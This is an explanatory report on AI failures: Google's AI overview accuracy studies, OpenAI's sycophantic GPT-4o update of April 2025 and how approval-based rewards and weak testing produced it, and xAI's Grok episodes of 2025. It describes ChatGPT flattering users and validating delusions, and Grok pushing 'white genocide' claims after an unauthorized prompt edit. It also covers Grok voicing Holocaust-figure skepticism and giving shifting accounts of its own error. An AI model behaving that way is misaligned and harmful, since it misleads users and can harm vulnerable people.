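For the best-known test, The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to run 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult, short factual questions. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer Gemini model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that linked to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

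Google replied that the study had "serious holes", that SimpleQA itself contains errors, and that its questions do not reflect what people search for. Oumi responded that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's own corrected version. The study is also limited because AI models judged the answers, people checked only small samples of those judgments, and Oumi sells tools for building such AI judges.

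The article's most alarming figure, tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, needs more caution because it assumes an overview on every search. Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found overviews on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April. At that rate the total would be about 7 million an hour, and even this assumes that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

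Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages cited for it. They found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. The true rate may be as low as 5.3%, because the researchers could not read social media pages that might have supported some of the claims. But the glue answer would have passed this test, since the Reddit comment did recommend glue. The test measures whether an overview matches its sources, so it cannot detect errors repeated from bad sources, which were largely responsible for the 2024 failures.

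Health answers have drawn the most serious criticism. Gregory's *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (The Guardian, 12 January 2026) reported that Google had removed some overviews after the newspaper's investigation. One gave false information about liver function tests that experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reported that Google had disputed the findings, saying that many examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews linked to reputable sources. Google also says that overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that these warnings do not appear when users first see medical advice. Google did not deny this.

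An audit of health questions suggests a wider problem. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the overviews. When an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. This inconsistency does not show which one was wrong, but it makes Reid's comparison with featured snippets less reassuring.

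*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and scored the overviews against physician-written checklists. The overviews received 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost far more accuracy points for missing content than for false statements. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made at least one. One such claim was that a patient should have blood levels checked every two weeks while taking a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews did much better on emergencies, advising care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of cases.

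These scores probably understate how well overviews handle everyday health searches, because the questions averaged 44 words and the physicians had written the checklists for longer chatbot answers. A language model did the grading, though it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The main results held when Agnoli and colleagues looked only at shorter questions. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the questions, so any limits it placed on health topics in 2024 now stop very few questions of this kind.

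Data voids also persist. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists, and Google listed him first, citing his victory. A Google spokesperson told The New York Times that most such examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". Probably nobody else searched for that, but anyone who wants to promote a product or a false claim can fill a data void in the same way.

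## The flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost anything users told it, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Google had called the errors in its search summaries isolated, but OpenAI did not say this about the flattery. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the problem almost at once, but he treated it as an annoying personality, and a week passed before the company explained in any detail how training had produced it.

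### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman announced the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise) and promised a fix. OpenAI published little about the update because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle.

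Users noticed the flattery right away. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one who mockingly asked about opening a cafe for soggy cereal and was told the idea "has potential". When another user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it (VentureBeat, 2025).

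In a more worrying exchange, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). VentureBeat described a similar exchange in which the user was only pretending to have delusions, but someone who really was ill could have typed the same words.

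By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It patched the system prompt late that night as a stopgap and began the rollback on Monday. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". On Tuesday he said that free users had the older version again and that paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI's staff gave different explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Will Depue, another employee, pointed to training on short-term user feedback. Late on 29 April, the company adopted Depue's explanation in a brief post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback, and the company published its full post-mortem on 2 May.

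McLaughlin gave the narrowest of these explanations, blaming the system prompt and not the training. In the post-mortem, OpenAI discussed the system prompt only as part of the remedy. The original prompt may still have made the flattery worse, but Jang said on Reddit that system prompts are too blunt to control this sort of behaviour reliably.

### What the first statements understated

The edge-case label fits this episode poorly. The update went to the default model of a product with 500 million weekly users, and asking a chatbot for an opinion on a business idea is ordinary. Neither Altman's posts nor the brief post described the flattery as rare.

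The early statements understated how serious the problem was. "Annoying" suggests a matter of taste, but in its brief post OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) could "cause distress". Three days later OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

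Altman later wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". After OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, in August 2025, it analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. The analysis did not establish that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, and it covered a period after the flattering update. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

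Severe harm can be rare even when the behaviour that causes it is common. Most people who get undeserved praise for a business idea will laugh at the praise or ignore it, but a few will quit their jobs to pursue the idea.

### How a reward for approval could produce flattery

In the brief post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison called the post "relatively thin".

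In its much more detailed post-mortem, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

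A developer can turn clicks into a reward by training a second model to predict which answers users will approve of, then using that model to score new answers. OpenAI did not describe its method. Whatever the method, people click soon after reading an answer, when a compliment feels good and before they have acted on the advice.

Suppose a user describes a plan to leave a steady job and open a candle shop, and the model writes two answers during training. The candid answer points out that the budget leaves out rent, while the flattering one calls the plan inspired. The primary reward scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs reward scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of *w* and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

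- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.375. When *w* is 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering answer 0.62, so training makes candour more likely. When *w* is 0.45, the scores are reversed and training makes flattery more likely. The primary reward is higher for the candid answer in both cases, but at the higher *w* it has too little weight to determine which total is larger.

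Two changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. In the same example, suppose a second change to the scoring adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's total. With that change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.6. With the thumbs reward alone, at a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher by 0.68 to 0.62. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so it could have approved each of these changes. It also evaluates the combined model, but that evaluation can catch the problem only if it tests for flattery.

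### How strong the evidence for this cause is

There is strong evidence that the update made the flattery worse. Complaints surged right after the rollout, and OpenAI compared the new version with the old one and called the new one "noticeably more sycophantic". The evidence about which change was responsible is weaker, because the rollback removed all of them at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two models. It published no such comparison, and it gave no rates of sycophantic answers from before and after the rollback.

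OpenAI had also seen cases where memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, worsened sycophancy, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give a more definite account. They write that teams met on the Monday, reviewed the components of the update and found that OpenAI had caused the problem by giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the post-mortem but does not independently confirm it, because OpenAI carried out the investigation they describe.

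OpenAI's two posts differ slightly on how new the thumbs signal was. In the brief post, the company described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of its usual approach, but in the post-mortem it described the signal as an addition in this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using this data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. The company may have used the clicks less directly before, for example to choose training examples.

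OpenAI's researchers also showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Training could therefore have given too much weight to user approval before April, and could have continued to do so after OpenAI withdrew one reward.

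### Earlier research had predicted the effect

AI researchers had described this problem for years. In 2021 one warned of "sycophant models" that "single-mindedly pursue human approval", and in 2022 Anthropic built a test for sycophancy.

A 2023 Anthropic study, summarized by Georgetown Law, is the work most directly relevant to the April update. It examined preference models, which learn from people's choices between answers and then supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers assembled 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. They found that preference models often favoured a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake over a more accurate answer that contradicted it. A model trained on such a reward would learn to confirm mistakes, even if nobody intended it to.

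That finding predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how heavily the developer weights approval and what else it rewards. Flattery about plans and opinions is also harder to detect and penalize than agreement with misconceptions, because a researcher can look up how mountains form but not whether a candle shop is a good idea.

OpenAI knew of the risk and had already included a rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. But in April 2025 it had not finished turning that rule into a reward or a test. Its models have since picked up other habits from rewards, such as mentioning goblins often.

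### Why the review did not stop the launch

OpenAI checked new versions in several ways before release. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harms by malicious users, but also included questions about suicide and health. Expert staff had long conversations with each model, which the company calls "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions and habits with those of people using the old one.

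The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B result was less reassuring than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to get thumbs-ups and then tested it partly by counting them. A good score was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. If users like flattery, it will raise both the training reward and the test score. A useful check would have measured something the training did not reward, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later.

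Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the rate at which people returned had become an important measure for him.

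According to the same report, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, though both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. OpenAI did acknowledge that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Still, the post-mortem alone gives the impression that the testers were vaguely uneasy, whereas the Times's sources describe a team that had correctly identified the fault.

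Earlier warnings had come from outside the company. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators then searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so the company had little idea how common such conversations were.

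After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, and to describe updates more fully. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

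### The restored version also flattered users

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and described it as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates had covered both GG and HH. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The thumbs reward and the other April changes can account for the difference between GG and HH, but not for the flattery already present in GG if OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward only in April. That earlier flattery may have come from training on users' choices between pairs of answers, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Restoring the old model removed only the most conspicuous part of the problem, though a reader of the May post-mortem could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had solved it.

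Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, joked that people were complaining because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Agreement that sounds measured draws fewer complaints than gushing praise for soggy cereal because it is harder to spot and to post. The drop in public anger after the rollback was therefore poor evidence that the remaining flattery was harmless.

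### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits now dispute whether the flattery was an accident. Their claims are allegations, and their lawyers chose which chats to quote, but the dates in the filings help show what the April update could have caused.

The best-known suit cannot be about that update, because it concerns a death about two weeks before the rollout. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025) reports that Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents' complaint concerns GPT-4o in general. They argue that his death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI (2025) responded that the complaint used selective portions of his chats that needed more context.

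According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in May 2025, after the rollback. Over the following weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had invented revolutionary mathematics that could break standard encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and each time it reassured him. He finally asked Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". His lawyers argue that the rollback did not prevent the harm, and the dates in the complaint support this.

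A third complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer who died in July 2025. It attributes a change in ChatGPT's tone by the end of April to the update. Its first example is a reply from 21 April, three days before the public rollout, in which ChatGPT told her that her girlfriend's mother was being unfair. The new version could have written it only if Alice Carrier was one of the few users in the A/B test. If she was not, the reply is further evidence that the previous version was sycophantic too.

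Florida's attorney general makes the broadest claim, calling sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations" in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it did not intend the behaviour. The evidence made public so far supports a position between the two. The employees' accounts show that OpenAI chose the version users returned to most after its own team had warned that this version flattered them, but not that anyone intended to build a model that flattered users. Intent may matter little to a user who took the advice, but it affects the remedy. Better tests are the main thing a company needs if it never wanted flattery, but a company that profits from flattery also needs a reason to accept lower usage.

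### Measurements of sycophancy since the update

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chat logs. He found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida complaint. These figures come from one extreme case and cannot be generalized to ordinary use.

The same complaint cites a larger analysis by The Washington Post, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations. Many questions deserve a yes, so the ratio can't show how much of this agreement was sycophantic without data on how often it was correct.

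A better test would ask a model the same factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match. Under the Model Spec, the facts in an answer should not depend on the user's stance. Anthropic and other researchers had published datasets for testing sycophancy well before the update, and the developer Tim Duffy released another test, syco-bench, within days of it.

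OpenAI claimed in August 2025 that GPT-5 had made significant progress in reducing sycophancy compared with GPT-4o, Fortune (2025) reported. Outside tests also favored GPT-5, although they measured how the models respond to people in distress, which overlaps only partly with sycophancy. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to them, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. That weakness matters most for cases like that of Brooks, whose delusion grew over 21 days and more than 300 hours of use.

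### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. The company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It still had a strong commercial reason to give people a chatbot they enjoyed. In October, six months after the flattering update, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

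OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced the removal on 29 January, saying that newer models now offered the warmth and the personality settings that GPT-4o's fans had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That percentage probably understates demand, because it was calculated from all users, although the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers.

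The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by The Decoder, reported a reason for the shutdown that was missing from the announcement. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. In the week before the shutdown, a California judge ordered 13 lawsuits consolidated over ChatGPT users who had died by suicide, attempted it, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

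Some users fought to keep the model. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he called its removal "evil". A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts they analysed from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Developers could still build products on the model through OpenAI's paid programming interface after the company removed it from ChatGPT.

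## Grok's unprompted “white genocide” replies, May 2025

About two weeks after OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, Grok began answering questions about baseball, television and dogs with remarks about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. One OpenAI employee had blamed the flattery on a system prompt before the company traced it to training. xAI also blamed a system prompt for Grok's replies, and in this case the evidence is consistent with that. However, xAI presented the change to the prompt as a single unauthorized act, even though something very similar had happened three months earlier.

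### What users saw on 14 May

X users can ask Grok a question by mentioning its account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. For several hours on Wednesday, 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in many of its replies. This is the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of a campaign of extermination. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* noted that journalists, courts and human rights groups have disputed the claim. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often promoted it. The subject was also in the news because the Trump administration had just brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

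When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok replied briefly about HBO and then moved on to white genocide and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid chant in which "Boer" refers to a white farmer, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave them, then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. When users complained that an answer was off topic, Grok would apologize and then return to the subject of South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

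### Why chance is a poor explanation

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, which can produce an odd answer, but an error in an answer about HBO should normally still concern television. Even if Grok had a one-in-1,000 chance of raising South African farm murders in reply to any unrelated question, three people who each asked one such question would all get that subject only once in a billion tries.

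The evidence also goes beyond selected screenshots. Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at The New York Times, read the page that lists Grok's replies and wrote that Grok "can't stop talking about white genocide in South Africa". Before the fix, Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo she had taken at a dog show and asking, "is this true?" Grok answered that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial".

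Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the replies kept making nearly the same points, although chatbot output usually varies. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. The answer she received closely resembles one about baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Both answers describe the claim as contested, report what "some argue" about violence against white farmers, and then cite "Kill the Boer".

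A photo of a dog and a question about a salary have nothing in common that could lead to South Africa, so the cause was probably something the model received with every question or something built into the model. The system prompt was only one possibility. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answer to almost anything. Anthropic had found the parts of the model that represent the bridge and amplified them, which takes far more work than editing a prompt.

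Grok's replies went wrong and recovered within a day. That speed is a better clue to the cause than the fixation on "white genocide". Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly, without caring about side effects, would edit the system prompt.

Golbeck also thought that whoever did it had mistakenly made the answer come up far more often than intended. An instruction that begins "When asked about South Africa" affects very few replies, while one that begins "When answering questions" affects them all. Zeynep Tufekci, who studies AI and complex systems, reached a similar conclusion from a purported instruction that Grok produced, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025). If they are right, a more careful edit would have slanted only the answers to questions about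 South Africa. Those answers would have looked relevant, so the instruction might have stayed in place much longer.

### What xAI admitted

xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday, 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated company policy, and it had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI had since reversed it, Bloomberg Law reported.

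The company promised three new controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

xAI did not dismiss the failure as an edge case. It did not call the replies rare, and it did not blame the people who had asked the questions. Within two days it had identified the faulty part of the system and the time of the change, which is more than Google disclosed about Gemini's pictures in the same time. The narrow part of its statement was the word "unauthorized", which made the episode a single breach of an otherwise sound process.

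The timing supports xAI's explanation, since users noticed the replies on the day of the change and the replies stopped within hours. But xAI did not say how many replies were affected, and outsiders could no longer count them properly because many had been deleted.

Later work by The New York Times makes it more plausible that a prompt could have such a large effect. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under different system prompts that xAI had previously used. The answers changed with the prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*. Testing the 14 May edit the same way would require the altered text.

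xAI did not include that text in its statement, and it named nobody. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company, but the phrase does not appear in the full statement that VentureBeat printed. Grok had used it in a reply to a user. xAI only implied that an employee was responsible, by promising to stop employees from making unreviewed changes. The Times's analysis, which followed Grok's prompts into July, still attributed the edit to an unnamed member of staff, in The Decoder's summary.

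Some people suspected Musk. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* guessed that he was behind the change but acknowledged that it had no proof, and the evidence is only circumstantial. The day before, Musk had shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road, which the original poster said stood for murdered white farmers. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo conceded that employees might have seen Grok contradict Musk and changed the prompt to please him. The early hour of the change does not rule Musk out, since it was already afternoon in Qatar, where he was about to land.

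### The February precedent

In February 2025, within days of xAI releasing Grok 3, X users found a line in the model's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line appeared when users asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and show its instructions.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that he said an employee had added it, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In another post, he said the person was a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had not been involved, that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that, in his view, the system was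 "working as it should".

He meant that users could read the prompt and report a bad line. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt also included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

The evidence about the cause is stronger for February than for May, because outsiders saw the instruction and could compare answers from before and after its removal. While the instruction was in place, Grok said in an archived conversation that it lacked the data to name the biggest spreader definitively, though it called Musk "a notable contender". Euronews (2025) found that after xAI removed the instruction, Grok answered "Elon Musk" without qualification. The comparison covers only one question, but the answers differed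 in the way one would expect from the instruction.

Grok's answer later changed. In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name Musk or Trump, even when it rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed, so The Decoder suspected the company was also steering Grok by other means, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but Grok's answers can also vary with the wording of the question and the posts it retrieves. In May, AFP reported that Grok had recently suggested Musk was the most likely candidate.

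### One breach or weak control

Both of xAI's explanations may be accurate, if incomplete. In February, a new employee may have misjudged what the company wanted, and in May someone else may have deliberately evaded its rules. Any organization can be harmed by an insider with legitimate access, and two incidents are a small sample.

Still, in both incidents a politically loaded instruction on a subject of personal concern to Musk went live without proper approval, and users noticed it before xAI announced anything. Accounts of the February incident differ. Babuschkin said that the employee had not asked anyone, while The Decoder reported that the change had slipped through a review before a larger update. In May, according to xAI, someone got around an existing review process. Review provides little protection if it can miss such an instruction or if an employee can skip it.

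Blaming individuals also does little to reduce the risk. Suppose 50 people at a company can each change the live prompt alone, and each has a 2% chance of making an unapproved change in a given quarter. The chance that at least one does is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Dismissing one culprit leaves 49 people and a chance of about 63%. Software that blocks any change a second person hasn't approved would reduce the risk much more, because two people would have to make the same mistake or work together. xAI has not said how many people could edit Grok's prompt.

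xAI also used the prompt for hasty fixes. In the same week in February, after Grok had said that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty, the company added a line to stop it from answering such questions while staff looked for the cause. Quick edits are useful in an emergency, but a team that often makes them has a reason to keep its approval process light, which makes unapproved edits harder to spot.

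xAI's promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review is the best evidence that weak control was part of the cause, because it concedes that they could do so before. The altered prompt explains why Grok talked about South Africa, and the weak control explains how the altered prompt reached the public. xAI disclosed the first in general terms but treated the second as an exception, even though Babuschkin's team had already had a warning in February.

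Of the three promised controls, only mandatory review would prevent a repeat. A monitoring team can shorten an incident once bad answers have appeared. Published prompts let outsiders spot a bad line, but only if the published text matches the one in use. In July, Willison found that a line xAI blamed for a new failure was missing from the published history. Publishing prompts also doesn't reveal fine-tuning or other ways of steering a model. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those.

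### The Holocaust reply

On 15 May, the day after the white genocide replies, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok said mainstream sources put the number at about six million, but it was "skeptical of these figures" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). It also condemned the genocide and called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The Independent noted that the US State Department's definition of Holocaust denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

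On Friday, Grok wrote to a user that the unauthorized change of 14 May had caused its skepticism and that the problem had been "corrected by May 15, 2025". In another answer, it called the reply a "programming error". In a third, quoted by Futurism (2025), it denied having been skeptical and wrote that "isolated incidents don't indicate broad reprogramming", which was the closest anything in the episode came to an edge-case defence. The Decoder reported that, as of 19 May, xAI itself had not clarified whether the prompt change was responsible.

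The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust reply might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general. The timing makes this uncertain, because the white genocide replies had stopped within hours on Wednesday and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. If xAI had fully restored the old prompt by then, the altered one could not have produced the reply. xAI gave the time of the change but did not say when it fixed the prompt.

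Grok's ordinary instructions are another possible cause. The prompts that xAI published on Thursday included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A model following these lines closely could treat a thoroughly documented death toll as doubtful because mainstream sources accept it. If so, the fault was in wording that xAI had approved, and reversing the unauthorized change would not have fixed it.

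There is some evidence against this too. By Sunday, Grok was citing the figure of six million and extensive historical evidence, and on 21 May it was still relying on mainstream academic sources. If the skeptical lines were still in the prompt on those days, they did not reliably produce doubts about the Holocaust. Repeating the question a few hundred times under each version of the prompt could show which version was responsible, but xAI published no such test.

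## Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Less than two months after xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt change for the "white genocide" replies, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic tropes, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first blamed users for manipulating the chatbot. Three days later, xAI said its own software had added old instructions to the prompt. That explanation fits most of what users saw on 8 July, but it doesn't rule out the language model as a contributing cause.

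### From "improved" to offline

In June 2025, Grok told an X user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

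On Friday, 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". At 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to Grok's public system prompt, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. In two of them, xAI instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

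The first answers to attract attention were partisan. Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, in Fortune). When a user in another thread asked whether a particular group was behind subversive themes in films, Grok replied that Jewish executives dominated the major studios. TechCrunch covered both exchanges in *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*.

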